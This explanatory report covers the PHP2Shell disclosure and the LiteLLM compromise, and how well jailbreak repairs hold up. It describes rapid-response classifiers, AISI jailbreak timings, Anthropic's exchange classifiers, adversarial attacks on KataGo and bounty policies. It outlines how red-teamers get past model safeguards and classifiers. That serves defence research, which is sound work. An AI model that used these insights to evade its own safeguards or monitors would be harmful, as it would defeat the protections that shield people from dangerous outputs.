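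Somebody may have known of the flaw at least three days before the leak, since Amazon's decoy servers recorded an attempt to exploit it on 17 October. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* reports that Amazon suspected a real attacker, because the attempt came through an anonymising network, but could not tell how that person had learned of the flaw. In Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* (2026), the PHP Foundation's director says that nobody had reported exploitation before the fix. Both accounts can be true, because Amazon did not know whether the attempts it recorded would have worked on a real server.

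Exploit attempts rose sharply after the release. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said the company had seen thousands in the 10 hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes and hundreds of thousands within two hours. It had seen millions by the end of the day, according to The Straits Times' *Cloudflare sees millions of exploit attempts after PHP disclosure*.

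These numbers probably include many requests that were not attacks. About a third of the PHP-related traffic that Fastly stored came from tools that labelled themselves as defensive checks. Fastly could not verify the labels, but the requests looked harmless. Fastly also tested two signatures that defenders were sharing to detect the new attack. In the hour it measured, 98.6% of the matches for one and 99.9% for the other came from an older campaign against React.

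### How many PHP attacks succeeded

Very few attacks have been confirmed. On 22 October the monitoring firm Hunt.io told Reuters that the criminals it tracked did not seem to have built a working tool, although Prince spoke of anecdotal evidence of break-ins, The Indian Express reports. On 24 October the PHP Foundation still knew of no successful attack, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*.

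Four weeks after the release, there were some confirmed break-ins. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* describes a handful, mainly at firewalls whose owners had left the administration page open to the internet. Cybernews' *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026) reports that suspected China-linked hackers had entered a network affiliated with the US government, and that the security firm Dream had identified dozens of compromised firewalls. The true number is probably higher. Fastly points out that successful and failed attempts can look the same to anyone watching traffic from outside, so the proof would be in the victims' logs.

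Most attempts probably failed because the flaws are hard to exploit. In TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026), Yotam Perkal of Pluto Security explains that attackers had to get past a protection that randomises where code sits in memory, and that most of the public demonstration code, much of it written by AI, did not work reliably on real systems. But by 23 October VulnCheck's researchers had built an exploit that got past this protection, according to *Miliony pokusů o zneužití chyby PHP2Shell, úspěšné napadení zatím nikdo nepotvrdil* on the Czech site Root.cz.

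A capable attacker would also have found many targets. Censys counted more than 34.4 million vulnerable installations on 23 October. On 19 November, Cybernews put the number of servers originally exposed at more than 50 million, with over half still unpatched. If the counts are comparable, operators fixed almost a third in two days and then slowed sharply. Outside scans are unreliable, though, because some servers hide their version number and some distributors add a fix without changing the number. Servers on PHP versions that the maintainers no longer support got no official fix, and Sundararajan, a computer scientist at IIT Delhi, notes that volunteers such as the Czech programmer Ondřej Surý did much of the patching work.

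After the leak, some operators took their websites offline because they feared attack before they could patch. They included the Metropolitan Police in London and Australia's cyber agency, whose site carried its advice on the flaw. In Britain 32 government services went down, largely as a precaution. Attackers had achieved very little by then, so most of the early harm came from the alarm, though without it operators might have patched more slowly.

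### Why embargoes broke in 2026

An embargo protects people only while everyone who knows about a flaw keeps it secret, and more people now know about any given flaw. Calif found the PHP flaws first, but OpenAI and Wiz, Google's security company, later found them independently. In April 2026 Anand reported a critical flaw in an online shop and learned that ten others had reported it in the previous six weeks. He asks how many more people found it but didn't report it.

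Dirty Frag is a flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that most servers run. In spring 2026 the researcher Hyunwoo Kim agreed a five-day embargo on it with Linux distributors. Other people had independently discovered the same class of vulnerability and published within hours, before any distributor had a patch ready. Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours.

The PHP embargo failed partly because of a misunderstanding. The forum user who posted the register numbers was a self-employed consultant who wanted to warn other administrators, according to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*. He wrote that his contact had told him there was no embargo, and that her own contact had told her the same. Dan Lorenc, who runs Chainguard, defended the company's early release of the fix, saying he had consulted several other researchers and given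 it to everyone, including non-customers.

Anand recommends that vendors fix critical flaws at once and that researchers stop waiting the usual 90 days before publishing. Shorter deadlines help only if somebody can write the patch in time. Garrity (2026) tracked 1,611 findings from Anthropic's models, all subject to a 90-day deadline. Developers had released 27 patches by 21 July. Publishing the rest on schedule would have revealed flaws to attackers that operators could not repair.

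### The LiteLLM compromise

On 21 October, the day of the PHP release, attackers used LiteLLM's release system to publish a malicious version of the program. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) quotes the company as suspecting that they had entered through a recently patched vulnerability. That would make this another case of attackers using a disclosed flaw, but LiteLLM (2026) later withdrew parts of its early explanation and published what it calls the definitive account on 23 October.

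The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises the company's analysis, which traced the attack to a disclosed key. On 27 May, somebody at LiteLLM put a settings file containing the master key to an experimental system into a public code repository. The team noticed and marked the exposed keys for cancellation, but never cancelled that one. On 10 October, 136 days later, an attacker used it to get into the system and take a login token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's code repositories, then used that token to obtain the tokens of two more engineers.

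LiteLLM had tightened its release process after an attack in March. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* reports that only an account tied to one laptop in the office could publish. Early in the week of the later attack, the team relaxed this rule so that two engineers could publish daily fixes. The attacker used one stolen token to start the malicious release and another to approve it.

The malicious version of LiteLLM was available on the main Python package index for under two hours and was downloaded about 49,000 times. It stole passwords and access keys, including keys for AI services, and about four and a half hours later the attacker was testing stolen cloud keys to see which AI models they could reach. Operators in the PHP case were safest if they installed the newest version at once, but those who updated LiteLLM automatically that morning got the malware, while those still running the previous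 version escaped it. Removing the malicious version did not disable the stolen keys, which worked until their owners replaced them.

LiteLLM could have closed the exposure window in this case on the first day by cancelling the key. The key already worked, so the window's length did not depend on how fast anyone could write an exploit.

### Whether to publish demonstration code

In SC Media's *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world*, Douglas McKee, who directs vulnerability intelligence at Rapid7, argues that withholding exploit code mainly deprives defenders, who need it to test whether their filters and alarms work. Capable attackers, he says, will write their own exploits for any flaw worth using. He adds that security companies can now give published code to a language model and have detection rules within seconds. He admits that unskilled attackers will use the code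 too, and cites React2Shell, a flaw in React that attackers exploited with public demonstration code against more than 50 organisations within hours in December 2025.

Some evidence supports him about capable attackers. VulnCheck found that about a third of the 2025 vulnerabilities used in ransomware attacks still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026. Attackers were also trying to exploit the second Langflow flaw before anyone had published exploit code.

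In *TLP Is Not a Suggestion*, the network company Akamai argues for restraint and criticises a researcher who published demonstration code for the PHP flaws before the patch was out. The title refers to the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels for who may pass information on. Akamai writes that being first brings publicity to whoever publishes, but leaves everyone without advance notice exposed for hours.

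McKee and Akamai disagree less than they seem to, because McKee also condemns reckless disclosure and Akamai's complaint is about timing. Publishing an exploit before there is a patch is hard to defend unless attacks are already under way, because it helps imitators much more than operators. The patching illustration gives a rough idea of what waiting achieves once the patch is out. If operators fix half of the remaining unpatched installations every 10 days, holding the code back from day 4 to day 30 protects about 6,300 installations from attackers who depend on published code. If fixing half takes 43 days, Verizon's median, the same delay protects about 3,200. The delay doesn't protect against attackers who can write their own exploits, and language models are enlarging that group.

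Delaying the release of an exploit can also make defenders' work harder. Christiaan Beek of Rapid7 told ITPro that, after the PHP release, many teams found it hardest to confirm that they were safe. They did not necessarily need an exploit for this, because a test that reports whether a server is vulnerable without taking it over meets much of the same need. Some of the tools Fastly recorded were presented as tests of this kind. Releasing such a test with the patch, and the full exploit some weeks later, looks like the better compromise, although a skilled attacker may also learn something from the test.

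## Whether a model repaired after one attack resists the next

The PHP fix of October 2026 protects a server from the two flaws it removed, whatever form an attacker's request takes. A developer who learns of a jailbreak can rarely offer users such complete protection against it.

### Why training is a weaker repair than a patch

A software patch changes particular lines of code, but a language model's behaviour depends on billions of weights, which training adjusts in small steps until the model gives the wanted answers to a large set of examples. To repair the model, a developer adds examples of the attack, each paired with a refusal, and trains it again. This corrects its answers to those examples, but its answers to similar prompts depend on whether it learned to recognise the attacker's trick or only the wording. Developers usually can't tell which by inspecting the weights, so they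 have to attack the model again to find out.

Retraining can also make a model worse at its legitimate work, so developers often leave the model unchanged and add a classifier. This is a second model that reads the user's prompt or the main model's answer and blocks apparent misuse. But a classifier also learns from examples, and an attacker can look for prompts that those examples did not cover.

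### A repair built from one example

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much protection a developer can get from observing a single jailbreak. They were pessimistic about building a defence that holds from the start, because others had publicly broken several leading defences within hours of release. They proposed that developers expect some jailbreaks to get through, watch for them and quickly block each kind they find. The repair has four steps.

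1. Collect at least one successful attack, for instance from a researcher's report or from the developer's own monitoring.
2. Generate variants. A language model summarises the strategy behind the example and then writes similar prompts aimed at other harmful requests. Peng and colleagues made 1,000 attempts for each kind of attack.
3. Train a classifier on the variants together with ordinary, harmless prompts, so that it learns to tell them apart.
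4. Check how many harmless requests the classifier refuses. It gives every prompt a score and blocks those above a threshold, which the developer sets so that refusals stay about where they were. Without this check the figures for blocked attacks would mean little, since a classifier that blocks everything also blocks every jailbreak.

Peng and colleagues tried this on six families of attack, using OpenAI's GPT-4o and two small open-weight models. After the classifier had learned from one example of each family, the success rate of further attacks of the same kind fell more than 240-fold. The success rate of variants altered to imitate attackers adjusting their methods fell more than 15-fold.

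These are the results for the best of five methods. Another had a language model write text-matching rules to filter out the attacks. From one example, it also achieved a more than 15-fold reduction on attacks of the same kind. But such rules are easy to evade by changing the text, and the method lost much more of its effect on the altered variants.

Much of the improvement came from the generated variants. Without them, the best method still let through 12% of attacks, averaged over both test sets, and with them about 1.3%. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need five or six tries for an even chance of success at 12%, and about 53 at 1.3%. A company that hosts the model is more likely to notice someone who makes 53 attempts than someone who makes five or six.

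The study is now two years old and tested the models and attacks of that time. The researchers also chose the altered variants themselves, and nobody studied the repaired classifier to search for a way past it, as an adaptive attacker would. The 240-fold reduction was measured on repeats of the same attack, and the 15-fold reduction on close variants of it. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how the repair works may design attacks around it.

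They also caution that they took the harmless prompts for training and testing the classifier from the same collection of real ChatGPT conversations, so its good result on harmless requests partly reflects its training on that collection. A quick repair is of limited use if a single harmful answer can do great damage, since the repair begins only after an attack has succeeded. It helps more where an attacker needs a long series of answers, or where people tend to try a jailbreak on something minor before using it for something dangerous.

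### How long experts need to defeat newer safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, comes closer to measuring the effort a new attack takes. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get a universal jailbreak for biological misuse working on the earlier model and more than seven hours on the later one, roughly 40 times as long.

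The expert needed only 10 minutes on the earlier model because they could find a publicly known attack and apply it. Publication had therefore made that model very quick to break. A model released six months later, by the same company or another, required the expert to develop a new attack. It is unclear how much of that improvement came from repairing published attacks. AISI credits extra safety training, real-time monitoring and a greater effort to find and fix universal jailbreaks, and its comparison does not separate their effects.

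Davies acknowledges in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on his AISI team's work, that hours are a rough measure. The comparison rests on two models and one team, whose members presumably get better at their job. If they do, the 40-fold increase understates how much harder the later model would have been to break with the skill they had when they attacked the earlier one.

The improvement is also uneven. In Davies's examples, his team needed about five hours to break one model's safeguards on biological misuse, but about 10 minutes to break its safeguards on other harmful requests. Across companies, breaking the safeguards on recent models took from about 30 minutes to about five hours. AISI attributes such differences to how much effort a company puts into its defences. More capable models are not much safer by default. In data from a public attack competition, a model's score on a standard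 test of ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness.

A later comparison suggests that a model's defences can improve in one area of misuse without improving in others. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) tested two successive models from xAI and counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. When experts guided the search, they found universal jailbreaks for biological misuse on Grok 4.3 but none on Grok 4.5. In every other area, Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3, and a random search found more overall on Grok 4.5. This does not establish that xAI trained Grok 4.5 on the earlier jailbreaks, but if it did, the benefit was limited to biological misuse.

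AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested by the end of 2025. In February 2026, it announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Automation makes expert hours a less useful measure of a system's resistance, because an attacker can use computing power and queries in place of skill. A developer would also want to know how many queries an attack takes and whether anyone would notice them.

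How much access an attacker gets from seven hours' work depends on how long the jailbreak lasts. Suppose an attacker wants access for 30 days, and the developer closes each jailbreak five days after its first use. The attacker needs six jailbreaks, which would take one hour in total at 10 minutes each, or 42 hours at seven hours each. If the developer never notices the first jailbreak, seven hours' work gives the attacker access for the whole month. Quick repair and safeguards that are harder to break are therefore more effective together than separately, at least against attackers who keep coming back.

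### Four generations of one company's classifiers

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe how Anthropic repaired its classifiers after people got past them. The older system had one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer. Attackers found that each could miss harmful content because it saw only part of the conversation. An answer could look harmless alone but be harmful in light of the question. Anthropic replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question while the model is still writing.

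This differs from training on examples of an attack. Cunningham and colleagues took the kind of classifier that already checked prompts and gave it the answer as well, with no special training for the new role. Such a change might help against attacks nobody has tried yet, because it removes a weakness that many attacks could exploit.

Anthropic then reduced the computation the system needs. In the two-stage version, a small classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The production version replaces the small classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on the main model's internal activity, which adds almost no computation. A probe and an ordinary classifier share fewer mistakes than two ordinary classifiers do, so an attack that gets past one is less likely to get past both.

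Anthropic paid outsiders to try to make each system answer eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It counted a "high-risk vulnerability" when a single attack got answers to more than five of them, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
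| Older pair of classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

The last row looks best but is weak evidence by itself. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce between three and four vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The three newer systems together provide stronger evidence, with eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, or 0.8 per 100,000, which is less than half the old rate. The comparison is imperfect because the systems protected different Claude models and Anthropic changed the questions and payments over time.

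The time figures mostly show the same trend. Four attacks got the older system to answer all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work. Only one attack did so against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. Nobody in the paid programme succeeded against the two-stage version, but experts outside it did find universal jailbreaks for that version, with substantial effort and automated tools. No attack in the programme got the production version to answer all eight questions either, over about 1,700 hours. Since outside experts broke the two-stage version when the programme's participants did not, that result may partly reflect who was testing the system.

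Anthropic made this improvement without increasing refusals. When it ran the production version on real traffic without letting it block anything, the system flagged 0.05% of requests. An earlier published version had refused 0.38%.

A successful jailbreak may also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions using two jailbreaks of the kind that had evaded the older system. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. The researchers find the gap between the two worrying because it suggests that an attacker who keeps looking could find a jailbreak that reduces the model's ability less.

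Everyone who wrote the paper works at Anthropic, which also ran the tests. AISI has independently concluded that attackers now need longer against the best defended systems, which supports the general trend but not these particular numbers. Davies says his team has come up with more sophisticated attacks each time defenders have made progress, and he thinks a lasting solution is a long way off.

### What happened when KataGo's developer trained on a published attack

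Companies rarely publish an attack, the repair and the next attack in enough detail for outsiders to compare them. The best public record of such a sequence comes from the board game Go, in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself and plays far better than any human.

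By the end of 2022, Wang and colleagues had trained a program, the "adversary", solely to beat KataGo. It got KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small enemy group. KataGo evaluated the ring's safety incorrectly, and the adversary captured it. The adversary won 97% of its games against that year's version of KataGo, but it was weak enough overall that human amateurs could beat it. People can also learn to carry out the attack and to defend against it.

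The researchers train an adversary by having it play many games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary can query KataGo's neural network for its response to any position, but cannot see the weights. It learns only from its own moves.

The results depend heavily on how much KataGo searches possible continuations before each move. This is measured in "visits", each of which is one step of the search. More visits usually make KataGo stronger and always make it slower. At 64 visits per move it already plays at a superhuman level. An attack that works at 512 visits but fails at 4,096 exploits a mistake that more search can correct, while one that still works at 65,536 exploits a mistake that remains even after a very long search.

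KataGo's developer, David Wu, began repairing it in December 2022. At first, he had 0.08% of its practice games start from positions based on the published attack, so that KataGo would learn how such positions turn out. Go players online found other forms of the ring, and adding these raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. Publication thus brought him some unpaid help. The repaired KataGo reliably beat the original adversary.

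The researchers responded by training the adversary further against the repaired version. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports what happened then and in the following year.

| Version of KataGo | Attacker | Visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the repair | Original adversary | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Original, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
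| December 2023 | Retrained again | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Retrained again | 65,536 | 56% |

The December 2023 version had received more than twice as much of the special training as the May version, but still lost more often to a retrained adversary. The gift attack was a new kind of attack in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones, expecting to capture one back, but couldn't because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network even received a signal marking the forbidden moves.

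In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift attack and the latest ring attack to the training. The researchers then retrained an adversary again, and it beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games, even at 65,536 visits. It won with a larger, more elongated ring.

### Nine rounds of attack and repair

One explanation for these failures is that Wu's repair was too limited. He wanted a strong Go program, so he devoted well under 1% of its practice games to the problem, and he used hand-picked positions. Tseng and colleagues therefore tried a more thorough repair, in which the defender played 18% of its practice games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. Once the defender stopped improving, they trained the adversary against the new defender, and then the defender against the new adversary. They did this nine times.

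Each repair worked against the attack it was meant for. With 256 visits, a defender soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it trained on, and it could generally still beat the earlier ones. If Tseng and colleagues had tested the last defender only against the first eight adversaries of the series, it would have looked close to safe.

The ninth adversary, trained against this defender, won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. A new adversary that had not taken part in the nine rounds won 81% of games at 512 visits. It was trained with less than 5% of the computing used to train the defender.

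Most of these attacks were variations on the ring. FAR.AI, the non-profit institute behind the work, calls several of the strategies "qualitatively new" in its summary, *Beyond the Board*, but the paper puts nearly all of the reliable ones in the same general class. The rings differ in size, in position and in the stones inside them. A human player would find these differences slight and each ring about equally easy to defend against. KataGo seems to have learned the variations it saw without learning what they have in common. This counts against repair by example, because the defender failed on close relatives of attacks it had trained against for nine rounds.

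Wu's KataGo used a neural network that processes the board in small local patches, and he had suggested that this might explain why it misjudged large rings. Tseng and colleagues tested the idea by training a Go program on a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. A retrained adversary beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Even the original adversary, which had never played a transformer, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. The weakness is therefore not limited to one network design. The researchers suspect that self-play training is the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never face an opponent that exploits its weakness. They leave open whether a much deeper transformer would do better.

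### Whether the Go attacks became costlier

New attacks were much weaker when the repaired KataGo searched for longer. The fresh adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096 visits by the time its training stalled, after the equivalent of 1,401 days on a single graphics processor. Another new adversary stalled in a similar way. By contrast, the original adversary had quickly learned to beat the unrepaired KataGo at high visits once it could win at low ones. The gift attack also lost much of its strength when KataGo searched for longer.

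The nine rounds of repair made the defender harder to beat when it had long to search, but apparently not when it had to move quickly. At 256 visits, the fresh adversary won more than 60% of games after 500 processor-days of training, sooner than the original adversary had learned to exploit the unrepaired KataGo.

The attackers' shares of computing (under 5% for the fresh adversary, 6% for the gift attack and 26% for the ninth adversary) understate how much computing attack took relative to repair. The comparison presumably includes the computing that originally taught KataGo to play Go, since within the nine rounds finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as repairing against them.

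That ratio of 18 to 1 matters for disclosure because finding an attack takes far more compute than training against it, and publishing the attack spares the defender the search. But publication also helped the attackers here, since every later adversary started from the original one or from an early stage of its training. This head start was not decisive for the fresh adversary, because the early version it began from accounted for only 164 of the 500 processor-days.

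An earlier exploit of KataGo, based on passing, was easier to defend against than the ring attack, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. As with software, how long a disclosure remains useful to attackers depends on the flaw disclosed.

### Repeated rounds with language models

Two papers from 2026 tested language models in a way similar to the nine rounds. In *RvB* (2026), one AI system attacked a guardrail and another rewrote it, over four rounds. At first the guardrail stopped no attacks, and a successful attack took 1.5 turns on average. By the last round it stopped 45% of attacks; most still succeeded, but a successful one took about 11 turns. Later versions of the guardrail also still worked against earlier attacks, as KataGo's defenders mostly did.

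*CHASE* (2026) trained an attacking model and a defending model against each other for three rounds. The researchers tested whether the repair carried over to five attack methods excluded from the defender's training. They scored how much the defender's answers helped with a harmful request, with 0 as the best result for the defender. The average score fell from about 0.48 at the start to 0.27 after the first round, 0.16 after the second and 0.12 after the third.

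This is a better result than KataGo's, since the defender improved against methods it had not trained on. But those five methods already existed, whereas the decisive test in Go used a new adversary trained against the finished defender. The shrinking gains could mean that the defender is approaching safety, or equally that it has little more to gain from training against this particular attacker. KataGo's nine rounds would also have looked encouraging before the last test.

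In *CHASE*, the attacker got through more often in each round, with its success rate rising from 51% to 62% and then 76%. But the answers it obtained became less useful, and its score for harmful answers fell from 0.47 to 0.24 and then 0.22. Someone who counted only successful attacks would conclude that the defender was losing. Anthropic saw a similar loss of quality when jailbreaks lowered Claude's accuracy on science questions, and this loss may be a common effect of repair.

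### How far the Go results apply to language models

Tseng and colleagues argue that if defences fail in Go, defending AI systems elsewhere should be even harder. KataGo generally plays far above human level, its opponent can only make legal moves, and becoming harder to exploit is part of becoming better at Go. A chatbot has none of these advantages. People can type anything into it, and every added refusal risks turning away someone with a legitimate question.

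The argument is convincing for the model on its own but weaker for a hosted chatbot, because the company has options that KataGo lacks. A chatbot can decline to answer, whereas KataGo has to make a move in every position, including those it misunderstands. A company can also put several different safeguards around the model, so an attacker has to get past all of them at once. It can monitor users and close suspicious accounts, while the Go adversaries played as many games as they needed against a copy that never changed. Tseng and colleagues suggest trying defences that update while an attacker is still learning, but they did not test any. Anthropic's red-teamers had permission to attack, and their hundreds of thousands of attempts are probably more than a company would tolerate from a suspicious customer.

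In another respect, Go makes the defender look better than it would with a chatbot. An adversary that wins 4% of its games has failed by any normal standard, but a jailbreak that works 4% of the time is still useful to someone who can keep trying. However, a successful jailbreak may produce an answer too poor to use, whereas every win in Go counts the same.

Language models may also learn more from an example than KataGo did, because their training includes much human writing about deception and disguise, while KataGo's included only Go. The 15-fold reduction on altered variants in *Rapid Response* and the falling scores in *CHASE* are consistent with this. But neither result comes from a test in which someone trained a new attacker against the finished repair, so they can't show that language models would resist such an attacker better than KataGo did. AISI's record comes closer to such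 a test, since its experts adapt to the system they are attacking, and they had got through every time.

The Go results are a good reason not to assume that a repaired hosted model is secure because it withstands the published attack and every earlier one. An attacker who trains against the repaired model may still defeat it quickly. The results are a poorer guide to how much effort this would take, which depends on monitoring and extra safeguards that KataGo never had. To find out whether a repair has worked, a developer should pay somebody to attack the repaired version, and should report how long the attack took and how useful the resulting answers were.

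Open-weight models are closer to the Go experiments, because KataGo is open too, but they are more exposed to attack. The Go researchers let their adversaries query KataGo's network but not change it. Someone who has downloaded a language model can retrain it, and AISI reports that basic techniques cheaply remove a model's learned refusals and that users can switch off any monitoring that came with it. One alternative is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that there is less for a jailbreak to extract. In October 2026 AISI reported that this works well for open-weight models of proteins, but that the protection may not survive further training.

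## How attacks on AI models are reported, and what is kept secret

Developers pay people to attack their models, but outsiders also find jailbreaks. A developer can train against those only after hearing of them. People who find jailbreaks often can't work out whom to tell and when they may publish, though people who find flaws in ordinary software usually can.

### The route for a software flaw

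Someone who finds a software flaw normally starts with the vendor's disclosure policy, which explains where to send a report and what testing the vendor allows. They can also go to CERT/CC, which has taken reports since 1988. CERT/CC tells the affected vendors, helps arrange fixes and an embargo, and publishes an advisory once the fixes are out. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) points out that this process prevents any single vendor from suppressing a finding for good.

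A vendor's decision about whether something is a flaw isn't always final. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) gives the example of the Apache Software Foundation, which assigns CVE numbers to flaws in its own projects. A finder who disagrees with the foundation can appeal to MITRE, which manages the CVE register. The severity of each flaw is scored with a standard formula, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS).

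Embargoes are also temporary. Anthropic uses its models to find flaws in other people's software. Under its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* policy, it aims to share details after 30 days for the more serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, or once there is a patch. Garrity reported a 90-day period for the findings he counted in July 2026, so Anthropic may have shortened it.

The system for reporting software flaws suits AI models badly. A server that runs an outsider's code clearly has a flaw, but everyone expects a model to make some mistakes. Cattell and his colleagues give the example of a spam filter, where telling the vendor about one missed email achieves little but an easy method for getting past the filter is worth reporting. With a hosted model, outsiders often can't tell which version they are using, and they can't reproduce a problem after it has been fixed. In 2024 Cattell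 and his colleagues could point to only two entries for machine-learning systems in the CVE register. CERT issued a notice about a method for evading Cylance's malware detector, but the method received no CVE number.

### What AI vendors agree to look at

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies whose products rely substantially on AI, drawn from lists published by the market research firm Gartner. They searched company websites, search engines and the platforms that host bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. They found 168 policies, some little more than an email address. The other 96 companies (36%) had no public channel for reporting flaws, though two may have gone out of business. About 40% of the companies ran a bounty.

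Only 48 companies mentioned AI flaws. The researchers divided these companies' text into 422 excerpts. Two researchers separately classified the same 100 excerpts to check that they agreed, and one of them then classified the rest. The table shows how many times policies accepted or excluded some of the main types of flaw.

| Type of AI flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
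| Authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements by the model) | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, but vendors seem to welcome reports when someone could lose data, an account or the model itself, and to be more reluctant when the complaint is about what the model wrote. This would explain why they respond better to reports of prompt injections than to reports of jailbreaks, since a prompt injection usually harms one of the vendor's own customers.

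Google said it excluded jailbreaks because a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and because preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. OpenAI likewise wrote that problems with a model are not separate flaws that it can fix directly. The argument about the user's own session is reasonable if somebody gets a chatbot to insult them, but not if they get instructions for making a weapon, because those put other people at risk.

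A company's policy is only a rough guide to what it does. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code, even though its policy did not mention AI flaws. Eight companies, including OpenAI, offered a separate way to report problems with models, but without a reward. Piao and his colleagues also could not see private bounties or internal testing.

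Even someone who wants to report a flaw may not know whom to tell. Many companies build products on another company's model, so a flaw found in a shopping assistant may be the responsibility of the model's developer. Piao and colleagues recommend that the company selling the product either forward such reports to the developer or disclose whose model it uses.

### Where a jailbreak report can go

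In August 2024 no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). Two years later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave found concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks at only two of the leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies run bounties for jailbreaks that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers must apply, be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement before submitting anything.

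Both men have a stake in this. Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety organisation MATS, finds jailbreaks himself. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which ran the Go experiments and tests models for developers and governments. If developers had to listen more to outside testers, FAR.AI would probably gain work and influence. Readers can check what the two men write about confidentiality against the published terms, but their account of how developers treat reports in practice relies largely on their own experience.

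In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI, now SpaceXAI, at the email address given in the company's bounty rules. His screenshots included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. In Google's product, he and Gleave found two ways to report a problem, marking an answer as unsafe and filling in a form to report unlawful content. Neither lets the user describe how the jailbreak works, and Google doesn't promise to act on either. Gleave has personal contacts at many developers, but he says they still dispute how serious a finding is and set their own timetable for fixing it.

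There are somewhat more ways to report attacks than the two sources suggest. In 2024, HackerOne's *Anthropic Expands Their Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* gave an Anthropic email address for safety reports from people outside the bounty. 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines* describes an independent bounty scheme that accepts jailbreaks and prompt injections. But an email address helps little if nobody answers, and sending a jailbreak to a third party doesn't oblige the developer to fix the weakness.

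Testing can also carry a legal risk, because most developers' terms of use forbid trying to get harmful answers. Many vendors promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow their disclosure policy, which is known as a safe harbour. Piao and his colleagues found this promise in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of the others. Barton-Cooper and Gleave doubt that it covers jailbreaks, since vendors often exclude them from these policies.

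The developers with the weakest safeguards may be the hardest to report attacks to. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR.AI's testers broke the safeguards of SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, while those of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held. This evidence is only suggestive, because it covers four models and Gleave's own organisation ran the test. It also does not show that bounties made the safeguards stronger, since a company that takes misuse seriously would probably both run a bounty and build better safeguards.

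### Silence after the fix

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions. Participants may say that the programme exists and that they take part in it. Without Anthropic's consent, they may not disclose any jailbreak, even one Anthropic has already fixed. They also may not disclose the questions, the safeguards or the models they tested. Anthropic may share or publish whatever they submit. OpenAI's agreement also requires participants to keep all prompts, answers and findings confidential, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave.

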